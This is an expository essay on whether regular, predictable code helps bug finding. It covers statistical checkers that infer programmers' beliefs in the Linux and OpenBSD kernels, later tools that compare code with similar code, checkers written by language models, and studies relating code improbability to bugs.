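This may also explain why code is more repetitive than ordinary language. In English, a change of wording often changes the meaning slightly. "Butter and bread" could suggest an unusual amount of butter, so a speaker sometimes has a reason to say it. A programmer seems to have no similar reason to write `i = 1 + i` instead of `i = i + 1`.

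Programmers may write familiar forms out of concern for readers, because those forms come to mind first, or because textbooks taught them. For a bug finder, the reason matters less than the fact that people, rather than the grammar, produce the pattern. An unusual line is therefore not necessarily a bug. A reversed comparison, for example, may slow a reader down, but the program still works correctly, so a checker that reported every departure from common practice would report many harmless ones.

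### Code without a human author

If regularity depended on concern for human readers, machine-written code might lack it. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, tested this on 787,562 functions from public projects in Python, Java and C. They gave three AI models each function's first line, which lists its name and inputs, and the programmer's description of what it should do, and had each model write its own version. They then trained separate n-gram models on the human code and on each AI model's code, and tested each n-gram model on other code from the same source.

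With names kept, the ranking of human and AI code varied by language. In Python, human code scored 5.06 bits per token, ChatGPT's code 5.26 and DeepSeek-Coder's 4.31. In Java, code from all three AI models scored below human code, which scored 4.33. In C, human code and Qwen2.5-Coder's code scored almost the same, at 4.61 and 4.59.

Improta and colleagues repeated the measurement after replacing each name and literal value with a label for its role, such as function or parameter. Human code was now the least predictable in all three languages. Human Python scored about 0.95 bits per token, and Python from the AI models scored between 0.75 and 0.82. ChatGPT's earlier high score therefore came from its varied choice of names, since the structure of its code was more uniform than that of human code. The fall from about 5 bits to less than 1 also shows that most of the uncertainty in code is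 about which name or value comes next, not what kind of token it will be.

The AI models also wrote more like one another than like people. An n-gram model trained on human Python had a perplexity of 33 on other human Python, which is equivalent to choosing among 33 equally likely tokens at each step. N-gram models trained on AI-written Python had perplexities of 88 or 89 on human code. The model trained on ChatGPT's Python predicted DeepSeek-Coder's code better than ChatGPT's own.

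But two features of the comparison make the human code look less regular. The human Python came from many authors across 12,632 projects, while each set of AI-written code came from a single model. The AI-written functions were also about half as long, and Improta and colleagues attribute much of the difference to code that doesn't handle errors or unusual cases. Shorter functions that do less are easier to predict, even if their style is no more conventional. The measurements show that AI-written code is regular, but they are weaker evidence that it follows conventions more closely than human code does.

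The models were also old by the standards of late 2026. ChatGPT here means gpt-3.5-turbo, and the researchers used gpt-oss-20B, a small model also from OpenAI, for C. They checked a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, only for faults, so the predictability figures may not hold for current systems.

AI now writes most of the new code at some companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stated in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. An AI developer is not a typical company, but a checker that learns common practice from recent code will increasingly learn the habits of AI models, including mistakes they repeat so often that they look like common practice. In the Python functions that Improta and colleagues collected, an automatic checker found about 27,000 unused inputs in the human versions and 213,000 in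 those by Qwen2.5-Coder. An unused input can be harmless, but it can also mean that the function ignores something it should use.

Code can therefore be regular even when a human didn't write it. Its regularity may still depend on human authors, because the AI models learnt from code that people wrote and could have picked up conventions that began as a help to readers. Training rewards these models for producing text like the text they learnt from, but not for having weights like those of any other network, so we can't yet infer from the regularity of a model's output whether its weights are regular.

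## Finding bugs in Linux and OpenBSD by inferring programmers' beliefs

Regular code helps a bug finder only if departures from common practice are often errors. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues applied this idea to the kernels of Linux and OpenBSD, two free operating systems. A kernel, the central part of an operating system, manages memory and hardware for all other programs, so one mistake in it can crash the whole machine.

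The group had already written checkers for kernel rules they listed by hand, such as the rule that code must release any lock it takes. They found that the hardest part was learning the rules, because hundreds or thousands of people had written Linux and had documented almost none of their conventions. Their new checkers inferred rules from the code itself, and recovered all the rules the group had listed by hand and ten to a hundred times as many new ones.

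### Templates and beliefs

The researchers supplied only the general form of a rule, which they call a template. One template is "`<a>` must be paired with `<b>`", where the checker fills the slots `<a>` and `<b>` with functions from the code. Filling them with `lock` and `unlock` gives the rule about releasing locks. The template also covers pairs of functions that the researchers had never heard of.

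The checker fills the slots by looking for signs of what the programmer believed. A MUST belief is a fact that the programmer must have assumed, given what the code does. For example, a programmer who divides by `z` and wants the program to work must believe that `z` is not zero. A MAY belief is a fact that the code suggests the programmer assumed, though the pattern could be a coincidence. If a function calls `a` and later calls `b`, the programmer may believe that the two calls belong together, or may have needed both for unrelated reasons.

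If two MUST beliefs contradict each other, something is wrong, even if no other code does anything similar. But a single MAY belief is weak evidence, so the checker has to count how often the same pattern holds elsewhere.

### Contradictions between MUST beliefs

The simplest checkers deal with pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses. A null pointer holds no usable address. Code dereferences a pointer when it reads or writes the memory at that address, and dereferencing a null pointer in the kernel can crash the machine. Engler and colleagues found this code, slightly shortened here, in a Linux device driver (the part of a kernel that operates one kind of hardware):

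```
if (card == NULL) {
    printk("capidrv-%d: ...", card->contrnr);
}
```

The programmer wanted to print an error message if `card` was null. But the message includes `card->contrnr`, which dereferences `card`, so trying to print it causes a crash.

To find such mistakes, the checker keeps a belief set for each pointer. The set is empty if the code has revealed nothing about the pointer. It is {null} or {not null} if the programmer must believe one or the other, and {null, not null} if the programmer must believe that both are possible. The checker follows each path through a function and updates the set as it goes:

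- A dereference implies that the pointer is not null. The checker reports an error if the set contains "null", and otherwise adds "not null".
- A comparison with null implies that both were possible beforehand, since otherwise the test would be pointless. The checker reports an error if the set was already {null} or {not null}.
- After the comparison, the set is {null} on the branch where the pointer is null and {not null} on the other branch.
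- Where two branches join, the checker combines their sets.
- Other statements pass the set on unchanged.

In the example, the comparison makes the set {null} inside the braces, and the dereference contradicts it.

The rule about comparisons catches the same mistake in the opposite order. In another driver, a function dereferences the pointer `tty` and, three lines later, tests whether `tty` is null. If `tty` can be null, the function may crash before it reaches the test, and if it can't, the test is useless. The checker doesn't determine whether `tty` can be null, but it detects that the code is inconsistent.

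This reasoning assumes that programmers don't write pointless tests, but some do as a precaution. Engler and colleagues considered a test a few lines after a dereference a likely error, but thought that one 100 lines later could be good practice. They set the limit at about ten lines, which they admit is arbitrary. They also had to stop beliefs from spreading out of macros, which are reusable fragments expanded into the code before compilation. A macro may test a pointer just in case, so the test isn't evidence of what the person using the macro believes. Almost all the false alarms they saw from the null-pointer checkers came from macros.

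Beliefs can also spread from one function to another, which let the group look for security holes. The kernel must not directly dereference addresses passed to it by ordinary programs, because a malicious program could choose an address that gives it control of the machine. Kernel code must use special copying routines instead. But driver authors had no consistent way of marking which pointers came from ordinary programs, and the group had found it impractical to sort them by hand.

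The checker treats a dereference as evidence that the programmer believes a pointer is safe, and passing the pointer to a copying routine as evidence that they believe it is dangerous. It reports any pointer for which it finds evidence of both beliefs. In one Linux function, the programmer copied a user's data to a safe place but then passed the original pointer, instead of the copy, to a second function that read from it directly.

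The checker also compared functions that the kernel uses interchangeably. For example, each driver supplies its own function for writing to its device, and the kernel calls them all in the same way. Fifty-five of these functions treated their second input as dangerous, but two dereferenced it directly. A single function that treated the input as dangerous would have been enough to reveal the contradiction, because all of them receive the same kind of pointer.

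### Ranking MAY beliefs

Kernel code rarely states which lock protects which data. Engler and colleagues use an invented program with one lock and two variables, `a` and `b`, to explain how a checker can infer this. The program holds the lock during three of its four uses of `a`, but only one of its three uses of `b`. Holding a lock while using a variable that doesn't need it is harmless, so no single use proves that the lock protects either variable.

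The checker begins by treating every MAY belief as if it were a MUST belief. It assumes that the lock protects both variables, and counts how many uses of each obey this rule. It then ranks the violations by the score

z = (e/n − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

where n is the number of cases checked, e is the number that obey the rule, and p0 is an expected share of obedient cases, which the group usually set to 0.9. The denominator is the standard error, a measure of how much the observed share would vary by chance in a sample of n cases. The score is therefore the number of standard errors by which the observed share exceeds or falls short of p0.

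If a rule holds in 999 of 1,000 cases, the observed share is 0.099 above p0 and the standard error is about 0.0095. That makes z about 10.4, so the one violation is a strong candidate for a bug. For `a`, 3 of 4 uses obey the rule, so z is −0.15/0.15 = −1.0. For `b`, 1 of 3 uses obeys it, so z is −0.567/0.173, or about −3.3. The checker would rank the unprotected use of `a` above the two of `b`, though in a real kernel all three would be far down the list.

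*System-specific static bug finding*, a later talk by Engler, Chou and colleagues, shows why a plain percentage would rank rules badly. A rule that held in the only case checked would score 100% and rank above one that held in 990 of 1,000 cases, which would score 99%. With p0 at 0.9, their z scores are 0.3 and 9.5, which reverses the ranking.

The choice of p0 can change the order of the list. Suppose one rule holds in 800 of 1,000 cases and another in 99 of 100. With p0 at 0.5, the first scores 19.0 and the second 9.8. With p0 at 0.9, the first scores −10.5 and the second 3.0, because a higher p0 gives more weight to consistency and less to the number of cases. *How to find lots of bugs in real code*, another talk by Engler, Chelf and colleagues, includes part of a real ranking of errors in which code uses memory after freeing it. At the top is `kfree`, the usual Linux function for freeing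 memory, with 2,623 checks, 60 errors and a score of 48.87. That score fits a p0 of 0.5, whereas 0.9 would give about 13.2.

At first the group treated every belief with a z above a set threshold as true and reported all violations together. If the threshold was too low, false alarms swamped the results, and if it was too high, the checker found nothing interesting. Later they ranked the error reports, read them from the top, and stopped when too many were false.

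They built three checkers of this kind. One treats every function as if it can fail, and counts how often callers test a function's result before using it. Another treats every function as if it frees any memory passed to it, and counts how often callers avoid that memory afterwards. The third looks for pairs of calls that belong together, selecting them from about 130,000 distinct sequences of related calls in Linux.

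Sometimes the checker doesn't need to count. If code takes a lock, uses only one shared variable and releases the lock, its author must believe that the lock protects that variable, because a lock has to protect something. The group also found it useful to reverse a rule. For example, if hardly any callers test whether a function has failed, the few that do may have misunderstood the function.

### What the checkers found

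The table gives the errors and false alarms that Engler and colleagues counted.

| What the checker looks for | Kind of belief | Errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dereferencing a pointer after finding it null | MUST | 79 | 26 |
| Testing a pointer for null after dereferencing it | MUST | 102 | 4 |
| Testing a pointer whose state is already known | MUST | 24 | 10 |
| Dereferencing a pointer from an ordinary program | MUST | 35 | 19 |
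| Using a result without checking for failure | MAY | 195 | 37 |
| Using memory after freeing it | MAY | 23 | 11 |
| Leaving out the second of two paired calls | MAY | 23 | 11 |

The count of 19 false alarms in the fourth row leaves out one older version of Linux, which supplied five of the 35 errors. For the other versions, 19 of 49 reports were false. The researchers considered this rate acceptable because each real error was a security hole.

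Of the 481 errors in the table, 240 came from contradictions between MUST beliefs. A contradiction within one function would be suspicious even if every programmer had a different style. Finding the other 241 errors depended on what most programmers did, so they support the regularity explanation more directly.

The researchers judged which reports were real errors, though they acknowledge that they were not kernel developers. They sent almost all of the errors to kernel developers, and many led to corrections, including every error in the fourth row. The kernels were also a demanding test, because the group had reported errors in earlier versions and developers had already fixed many of the easy ones. In a companion study, *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (2001), Chou, Yang and colleagues estimated that errors of three common kinds stayed in Linux for an average of 1.8 years,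 so ordinary use and testing had evidently missed many of them.

The counts of false alarms depend on when the researchers stopped reading. For freed memory, they read the reports for only the 14 top-ranked functions, and they would have found a larger share of false alarms further down. The results also don't show how many errors the checkers missed.

Members of the group later founded Coverity, which sold a bug finder based on this research. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, a 2010 retrospective, reports that users began to ignore the tool when more than about 30% of its reports were false. Two of the three MAY checkers slightly exceeded that level. Checking for contradictions did well commercially, and the later talk by Engler and colleagues calls the null-pointer check "trivial, amazingly effective". The same talk lists statistical inference among the techniques that were hard to sell,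 because customers were less patient than the researchers and knew less about how the tool worked.

### The seg_alloc bug

One of the worst errors that Engler and colleagues found was of a type they had not thought to look for. It involved `seg_alloc`, a Linux function that returned a pointer if it succeeded. Most such functions return a null pointer if they fail, but `seg_alloc` returned an error code encoded as a pointer, which callers could detect only with a test called `IS_ERR`.

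The checker for unchecked failures reported a caller that had correctly tested the result of `seg_alloc` with `IS_ERR`, because it didn't recognise that test. The false alarm puzzled the researchers. The checker ranks functions by how often callers compare their results with null, and nobody who understood `seg_alloc` would do that. They searched the checker's records and found another caller that had compared the result with null.

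That caller could never detect a failure, because the disguised error code is not null. If `seg_alloc` failed, the kernel would treat the error code as a real address and write to it, damaging whatever was stored there. It would also save the false address in a table, so the damage could recur.

The checker had classified both callers wrongly, flagging the correct one and counting the faulty one as an example of good practice. It still helped because it drew attention to an inconsistency, which a person then had to investigate.

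The group then wrote a checker for this convention. If any caller tests a function's result with `IS_ERR`, all its callers should. Among 295 calls, the checker caught five errors and raised six false alarms. The errors were the reverse of the original one. Programmers had used `IS_ERR` on functions that return null when they fail.

### What the method relies on

Finding a contradiction takes only two pieces of code, but ranking MAY beliefs takes many. With p0 set to 0.9, a rule with one violation scores exactly 0 if it has ten cases, about 0.7 if it has 20 and 3.0 if it has 100, so a rule about a function with few callers will never reach the top of the list. Kernels suit the method because their code calls the same functions thousands of times.

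The checkers also depend on names, which Engler and colleagues call latent specifications because programmers use them to communicate their intentions to other programmers. Checking every function that might free memory would have taken too long, so the checker considered only those whose names contained a string such as "free" or "dealloc". When looking for paired calls, it gave extra weight to names containing "lock", "unlock", "acquire" or "release".

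Other conventions helped to remove false alarms. Kernel programmers often test for a situation that should never arise and, if it does, call `panic`, which stops the machine. When the test is for a null pointer, the code after the call can't run with one, but a checker that treated `panic` as an ordinary function would report an error there. A 16-line addition that recognised such calls removed hundreds of false alarms. Some kernel functions accept pointers from both ordinary programs and the kernel, and programmers marked the difference with variables named `from_user` or `to_user`. The security checker used these names to ignore the safe cases.

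A later tool from the same group, described in *From Uncertainty to Belief* (Kremenek, Twohey and colleagues, 2006), inferred which functions in the Mac OS X kernel hand out or take back resources such as memory. Looking for ten telling strings in the function names, such as "alloc", raised its accuracy from 81.2% to 89.1%. Names alone, without evidence of how programmers used the functions, did much worse, so they can supplement that evidence but can't replace it.

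Engler and colleagues say they succeeded partly because people have to understand code. Programmers usually give an important operation its own function and a recognisable name, which helps readers and lets a checker find every place the operation occurs.

Finally, the method works only if most programmers are right. Engler and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that if most were wrong, there would be more serious problems than a few bugs. But the majority is more reliable for some rules than for others. Chou and colleagues examined a rule that kernel code holding certain locks must not call a function that may have to wait. Many developers seemed not to know the rule, and violations of it were among the most common errors in the study. For some types of error, rates were also three to seven times higher in drivers than in the rest of the kernel, perhaps because the people who wrote the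 drivers knew the device better than the kernel. Engler and colleagues suggest that a checker could allow for this by giving more weight to code with few known errors.

### Copied errors

The z score treats each case as independent evidence, which Engler and colleagues compared in their talk to a separate coin toss, but real errors are not independent. In one directory of Linux networking code, the group's checker for the rule about waiting found 22 errors in 152 checks, when about two would be expected if errors were spread evenly. Chou and colleagues found that errors clustered most where programmers who didn't know a rule had also copied and pasted code.

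Engler and colleagues report several copied errors. The function that tests `tty` after dereferencing it comes from code that somebody had pasted into twenty places, so as many as a fifth of the 102 errors of that type may come from one mistake. One use of freed memory appeared in seven places, and five drivers contained the same failure to release a lock.

Copying code can hide the violation of a MAY belief. Suppose 99 of 100 independent cases obey a rule, which gives a score of 3.0. If somebody pastes the faulty case until there are 20 copies of it, 99 of 119 cases obey the rule and the score falls to −2.5. The program now contains 20 errors instead of one, and a person using the checker is less likely to notice any of them. Copying doesn't hide a contradiction between MUST beliefs, because the checker can find it in each copy separately.

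The checkers still found the errors copied into five and seven places, probably because these errors involved common operations, such as taking the main kernel lock, that most programmers handled correctly. If a function is rarely used, the same number of copies could outnumber its correct uses and cause the checkers to miss the error. A count of errors found can't show how often this happened.

Programmers can also copy a practice that used to be correct. In one commercial system, a function called `GetFrame` could originally fail, so its callers tested for failure. Its developers later changed it so that it never returned to the caller, which made the tests pointless. Nobody removed them, and programmers writing new code copied them, thinking this was the proper way to call the function. The checker flagged `GetFrame` because only some callers tested for failure. If every caller had included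 the test, the checker would have found no inconsistency and reported nothing.

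## Later tools that compare code with similar code

Engler and colleagues had to give their checkers the general form of each rule, and most of their rules concerned one or two functions. Later researchers still assumed that common practice is usually correct, but changed what they compared. Some compared whole functions that do the same job, some pooled code from unrelated programs, and one group compared fragments after removing all the names.

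### What the tools compare

*PR-Miner* (Li and Zhou, 2005) looks for rules without specifying their form. It reduces each function in a program to the set of elements it contains, such as the functions it calls and the types of its variables. It then searches for combinations that occur in at least 15 functions and turns them into rules such as "a function that contains A and B also contains C". The confidence of this rule is the share of functions with A and B that also have C. PR-Miner keeps rules with a confidence of at least 90% and reports the functions that break them, ranked by confidence.

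In Linux, for example, 29 functions call both `scsi_host_alloc` and `scsi_add_host`, which set up and register a connection for devices such as disks. Of these, 27 also call `scsi_scan_host`, which looks for the devices, so the rule that functions making the first two calls also make the third has a confidence of 93%. Li and Zhou reported the other two functions to the developers as bugs. PR-Miner extracted 32,283 rules from Linux in 42 seconds. Only 14% of the rules had two elements, so a template for pairs would have missed most of them.

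PR-Miner treats a function as a set, so it ignores order and branches. If a function releases a lock on one path but not on another, it still contains both calls, and PR-Miner accepts it. Gopalakrishna, Spafford and Vitek (2006), in *FaultMiner*, therefore compared the sequences of calls along separate paths. They found two potential new vulnerabilities and four known bugs in four widely used programs.

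*Cross-checking Semantic Correctness* (Min, Kashyap and colleagues, 2015) compares functions that different people wrote for the same purpose. A file system organises the files on a disk, and Linux includes dozens of them. Each supplies its own version of standard operations such as renaming a file, much as each driver supplies its own function for writing to its device. The researchers ran their tool, Juxta, on 54 file systems. It follows the paths through each version of an operation and records what the code tests, changes and returns.

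The Juxta paper illustrates its measure of deviance with three invented file systems, whose rename functions refuse a request under different conditions. The first refuses if option A or option B is set, the second only if both are set, and the third if option C is set. Juxta gives each path that ends in a refusal a weight of 1, divided equally among the options it tests. The first function has one such path for A and another for B, so each option gets 1. The second has a single path that tests both, so each gets 0.5. In the third, C gets 1. The averages over the three file systems are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.33 for C. The three functions' differences from these averages add up to 1.3, 0.3 and 1.7 respectively, so the third function is the most deviant.

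Juxta uses entropy to measure how evenly cases are divided between a few alternatives. If 50 file systems are split evenly between two settings, the entropy is 1 bit and neither setting is the norm. If 49 use one setting and one uses the other, the entropy is about 0.14 bits and the exception is suspicious. Juxta found such an exception in the file system XFS, which requested memory with a setting that allowed the kernel to call the file system again while it was still busy. This error could make the system hang and had been there for seven or eight years.

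*APISan* (Yun, Min and colleagues, 2016) compares all the calls to the same function, including calls from different programs. It records the circumstances of each call, such as how the caller tests the result and what it does next. If at least 80% of the calls follow a pattern, APISan reports the ones that don't. For example, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, has a function that prepares to generate a key. Callers normally free some memory when this function fails, and APISan found one that didn't. A checker that looked only for pairs of calls could miss this, because the call that frees the memory is required only after a failure.

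*Finding Bugs Using Your Own Code* (Ahmadi, Mirzazade Farkhani and colleagues, 2021) presents FICS, a tool that compares fragments within a single program and needs no shared interface or function names. According to topicsec's blog summary of the same name, FICS starts from a variable and collects the statements its value passes through. It keeps the types of variables but removes their names and all literal values. It first groups fragments that contain similar numbers of the same instructions. It then also compares how the instructions are connected, which separates different versions of the same operation. FICS treats the majority version in each group as correct.

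*DeepBugs* (2018) takes the opposite approach and looks for names that don't fit their place. Suppose a program calls `setSize(height, width)`, but similar calls elsewhere put the width first. Both inputs are numbers, so the language's rules don't reveal the mistake. DeepBugs represents names by their meaning, so it can learn from calls that use related words. It learned to distinguish correct code from faulty code by training on 150,000 JavaScript files. There weren't enough real bugs to train on, so the faulty examples came from altering existing code. The unaltered code served as the correct examples, which assumes that most of it was right.

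### Bugs and false alarms

The table gives the results for the reports that the researchers read. The figure of 150 for DeepBugs is calculated from the 102 mistakes it found and its stated rate of 68% true reports.

| Tool | Code checked | Reports read | Counted as bugs | Not bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-Miner | Linux | 60 | 16 | 73% |
| PR-Miner | PostgreSQL, a database | 60 | 6 | 90% |
| Juxta | 54 file systems | 710 | 118 | 83% |
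| APISan | Linux, tests of results only | 445 | 54 | 88% |
| FICS | Five programs | 1,821 | 121 | 93% |
| DeepBugs | JavaScript programs | about 150 | 102 | 32% |

Most of these rates are far higher than the 16% to 32% that Engler and colleagues reported for their checkers based on MAY beliefs. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because some researchers read only the top of a ranked list. But the early checkers looked for a few kinds of mistake their designers already knew were serious, whereas PR-Miner and FICS report departures from any pattern they find.

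Researchers also differ in what they count as a bug. The 121 bugs counted for FICS are potential bugs, and developers confirmed 22 of them. Another 95 reports concerned poor style. Min and colleagues write in one place that developers confirmed all 118 of Juxta's bugs, but they mark only 65 as confirmed in their list. Yun and colleagues found 76 new bugs with APISan across all the programs they checked, and developers had confirmed 69 of them.

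Li and Zhou judged that 20 of the 44 false alarms in Linux could still help to document the code. One of them concerned a function that takes a lock and never releases it, because its purpose is to take the lock for its caller. A programmer can learn from that report that the function's callers must release the lock.

### When the unusual code is correct

Many false alarms came from correct code that differed from the majority for a good reason. Juxta reported that the file system Ceph doesn't check whether users have permission for certain operations, but Ceph stores files on remote servers, which do the checking. Most programmers use `strcmp`, a function that compares two pieces of text, to find out whether the texts are the same, so APISan flagged the few uses that put them in alphabetical order.

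APISan sometimes flags correct code when there are two correct ways to do something. Some Linux functions return zero if they succeed and a negative number if they fail, so a caller can test for either. If most callers test for a negative number, APISan flags those that test for zero. The choice between the tests is a harmless preference, like writing `i = i + 1` instead of `i = 1 + i`.

Such cases can occur even when a rule has high confidence. PR-Miner found a rule about freeing memory that held in 480 of 481 functions, and the one function that broke it was correct.

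The majority can also be wrong. Linux may switch a damaged file system to read-only mode while programs still have files open. Juxta found that a few file systems, including ext3 and ext4, returned an error if a program then tried to force its changes onto the disk, while most never checked for read-only mode. Min and colleagues concluded that the minority was right, because a file system without the check might overwrite a disk that it should leave alone. The missing check accounts for 43 of the 118 bugs they listed. By the time of publication, developers had reviewed or accepted corrections for only two of the 43.

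As with `seg_alloc`, the tool found an inconsistency and people had to work out which code was wrong. Mansour Ahmadi, who led the work on FICS, said in Dark Reading's *Researchers Find Bugs Using Single-Codebase Inconsistencies* that the majority was wrong in only one of the cases they found, where two similar fragments were faulty and the third was correct. The researchers could notice this only because someone had written the third fragment correctly.

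### Selling a bug finder

False alarms matter more to paying customers than to researchers. *A couple billion lines of code later*, a talk by Chou, Chelf and colleagues, reports that Coverity had more than 400 customers by 2008. Coverity's users would tolerate a false alarm rate of up to 30%, and DeepBugs is the only tool in the table above that comes close to that limit.

Users also rejected correct reports. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* describes a programmer whose loop began with `for (i = 1; i < 0; i++)`. The tool warned that the code inside could never run, since 1 is not less than 0. The programmer called this a false alarm, believing that a loop always runs at least once. Engler and colleagues list similar replies in their earlier talk. One user thought that `&&` meant "or" rather than "and", and another insisted that C allows a program to write one place past the end of an array.

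The company therefore valued errors that were easy to explain. Engler and colleagues note that a user checking a report has to repeat each step of the analysis by hand, and that every added step is another chance for the tool to be wrong. They ranked reports that needed a lot of analysis lower, and gave up on some kinds of error because users found them too hard to diagnose.

Tools that compare code with similar code have an advantage here, because they can show the user a correct example. Ahmadi argues that FICS's many false alarms are tolerable because each report shows the two versions together and highlights the difference. That may be true for researchers who set aside time to read 1,821 reports, but Coverity's experience suggests that ordinary users would stop much sooner.

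Even a report that the user accepts may not lead to a fix. Engler and colleagues say that developers will fix every bug reported to them if there are ten, but not if there are 10,000. They suspected that a small share of bugs caused most of the trouble, and that fixing the rest could waste effort or even make a program worse, but they knew of no good way to identify the important ones in advance. Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, count a report as a false positive if nobody acts on it, even if the warning is correct.

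### Checkers written by language models

A language model can supply a rule without counting how often programmers follow it. *KNighter* (2025) describes a system in which a large language model analyzes a mistake fixed by a past correction to the Linux kernel and writes a checker to find the same mistake elsewhere. The system tests the checker against the original correction, then revises it automatically to reduce false alarms.

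A finished checker is an ordinary program, so it can examine the whole kernel without using the model again. Having the model read all that code itself would take too much computing, and it could consider only a small part at a time. The checkers have found 92 previously unknown bugs, which had been in the kernel for 4.3 years on average. Developers have confirmed 77 and fixed 57, and 16 of the bugs are listed in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities.

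KNighter can define a rule from one corrected mistake, even if the function involved has few callers or most of them use it wrongly, because the developer's correction is the evidence that the code was wrong. Common practice may still influence the rule indirectly, since the model learnt to program from large amounts of existing code and may draw on its conventions when identifying the mistake.

The method also depends on programmers repeating one another's mistakes, which is another kind of regularity. A checker based on a mistake that nobody else had made would find nothing new. KNighter's results therefore support the idea that shared patterns make code easier to check, but they don't show that unusual code is likely to be faulty.

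A tool can also look for inconsistencies within a single function, as Engler and colleagues did with MUST beliefs. *Non-Distinguishable Inconsistencies as a Deterministic Oracle* proposes this for security bugs, because there may be nothing similar to compare custom code with, and similar code may differ for good reasons.

### Bugs that the tools miss

A count of confirmed bugs shows that a tool can find errors that people have missed through years of use and testing. The confirmed bugs that Juxta found had been in the kernel for an average of 6.2 years. But the count depends on how many reports people read. Li and Zhou left 1,387 of PR-Miner's reports on Linux unread, and Min and colleagues left 1,672 of Juxta's. The count also leaves out any bugs the tool didn't report.

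Some of these omissions are predictable because PR-Miner, like the earlier checkers, can miss an error that has been copied repeatedly. Li and Zhou suggest using another tool to find copied code and counting each group of copies as one case.

To measure how much a tool misses, researchers need code whose errors they already know. Min and colleagues put 21 known bugs back into the Linux file systems, and Juxta found 19. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small, and file systems are unusually easy to compare because so many perform the same operations.

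APISan did less well when Yun and colleagues checked it against OpenSSL, whose consistent names let them list the relevant functions by hand. It inferred that callers must check the result for 164 of the 294 functions that allocate memory, and it recognised only 37 of the 187 pairs of functions that allocate and free memory. They attribute these misses mainly to functions with too few calls and to the limits of their analysis.

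They also compared APISan with UC-KLEE, a tool that explores the possible paths through a function instead of comparing it with other code. On the same version of OpenSSL, APISan found seven memory leaks and UC-KLEE found five, and neither tool found any of the leaks the other did.

*Investigating Next Steps in Static API Misuse Detection* (2019) measured this directly for MuDetect, a tool that learns how programs normally use library functions. Learning from a single project, MuDetect found 20.9% of the known misuses, and 21.9% of its reports were correct. Learning from other projects as well raised these figures to 42.2% and 33.0%. Code from elsewhere had barely helped Hellendoorn and Devanbu predict the next token, but here it supplied more examples of the same library calls.

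## Tests of whether improbable code is faulty code

A language model can estimate how probable each line of a program is without templates, function names or counts of what callers do. If improbable lines were usually faulty, a bug finder would need little more than these estimates. To test this, researchers collect many lines known to be faulty from records of past corrections.

### Buggy lines before and after the fix

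Ray and colleagues studied ten Java projects. Programmers save their changes in commits, each with a short message, and the researchers treated a commit as a bug fix if its message contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error". They counted every line that such a commit deleted or changed as buggy, and the lines that replaced them as fixed. The published study, from 2016, covers 7,139 of these commits, and an earlier version with a different design covers 8,296. The researchers read 300 commits by hand and found that the method had classified 96% correctly, but they checked only whether the programmer had described the commit as a fix, not whether each changed line was faulty.

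They scored the lines with the cache model, trained on all the other files in the project at the time. Buggy lines averaged 6.21 bits per token and other lines 5.34. The difference is statistically significant but small, at 0.26 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a random buggy line would score higher than a random other line about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

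The fixed lines scored about 0.7 bits lower than the buggy ones. The table shows how both differences depend on the size of the fix, measured by the number of lines it deleted from a file. Each difference is the midpoint of a range reported in the study.

| Lines deleted | Share of fixes | Buggy lines above other lines (bits) | Cohen's d | Buggy lines above fixed lines (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
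| 1 | 15% | 1.98 | 0.61 | 1.63 |
| Up to 7 | 44% | 1.16 | 0.36 | 1.01 |
| Up to 50 | 72% | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Up to 100 | 81% | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Any number | 100% | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.72 |

Some individual bugs show why a fix can make code more predictable. In Netty, a framework for network programs, a programmer had called `setSuccess` where the same file used `trySuccess` three times. Correcting the call lowered the line's score from 5.96 bits to 1.34. In Lucene, a search library, one line created a folder without checking whether this had worked. Adding the check lowered the score from 9.21 bits to 5.34.

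Another bug in Netty lowered the line's score instead of raising it. A programmer had copied an error message from elsewhere and forgotten to change the variable `maxChunkSize` to `maxHeaderSize`. The faulty line scored only 2.70 bits, because the model had already processed the original, and the correction raised the score to 8.45. In a third project, a correct line that set up a new activity log scored 9.89 bits, more than any of these bugs.

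The drop in score also depended on how long the bug had survived. Fixing bugs less than about nine months old lowered the score by about 2.7 bits. The drop was only about 0.1 bits for bugs between nine months and two years old, and there was no consistent drop for older ones. Ray and colleagues suggest that improbable bugs may be easier to locate, or may cause failures that users soon notice.

### Ranking lines for inspection

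Ray and colleagues then asked whether a programmer with time to read only 5% of the code should start with the most improbable lines. In several projects, choosing lines by their raw improbability scores worked no better than choosing them at random. A line that declares a new method, for example, usually scores high because it introduces a new name, but that doesn't make it likely to be wrong.

The researchers therefore compared each line only with others of the same grammatical type, and gave more weight to types that had often been faulty in earlier versions. For fixes of up to about seven lines, this ranking did 93% better than random reading within the 5% limit, though some of the gain came from the projects' bug histories rather than from improbability. The advantage disappeared when they included fixes of every size and counted a bug as found once the reader reached any of its lines,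 because random reading will usually hit some part of a large bug.

The ranking performed about as well as PMD and FindBugs, two popular bug finders that mostly look for known faulty patterns. Sorting the tools' warnings by improbability, within each level of priority, improved their results. But these tools are a low standard for comparison. On releases of the database Derby, PMD gave between 140,000 and 192,000 warnings, while users and developers reported between 89 and 147 bugs. Ray and colleagues credited the tools for any warning on a buggy line, even if the warning concerned something else. In practice, a relevant warning would be more useful than a high improbability score, since it shows the programmer what to look for.

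### Leaving out unrelated changes

Programmers often mix other work into a bug fix, such as renaming a variable or tidying a function. Ray and colleagues knew that some of the lines they labeled "buggy" were therefore probably sound. They expected these lines to weaken the results, since sound lines should be more predictable, and cited as evidence the larger differences in predictability for small fixes.

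*Do bugs lead to unnaturalness of source code?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on two collections of bugs that leave out unrelated changes. Buggy lines were again often less natural than other lines, but the fixed lines were, on average, as unnatural as the buggy ones. *An Empirical Study on the Relationship between Defects and Source Code's Unnaturalness* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same with more collections and in several programming languages, except for bugs where a check is missing or wrong. Fixing these made the code significantly more natural.

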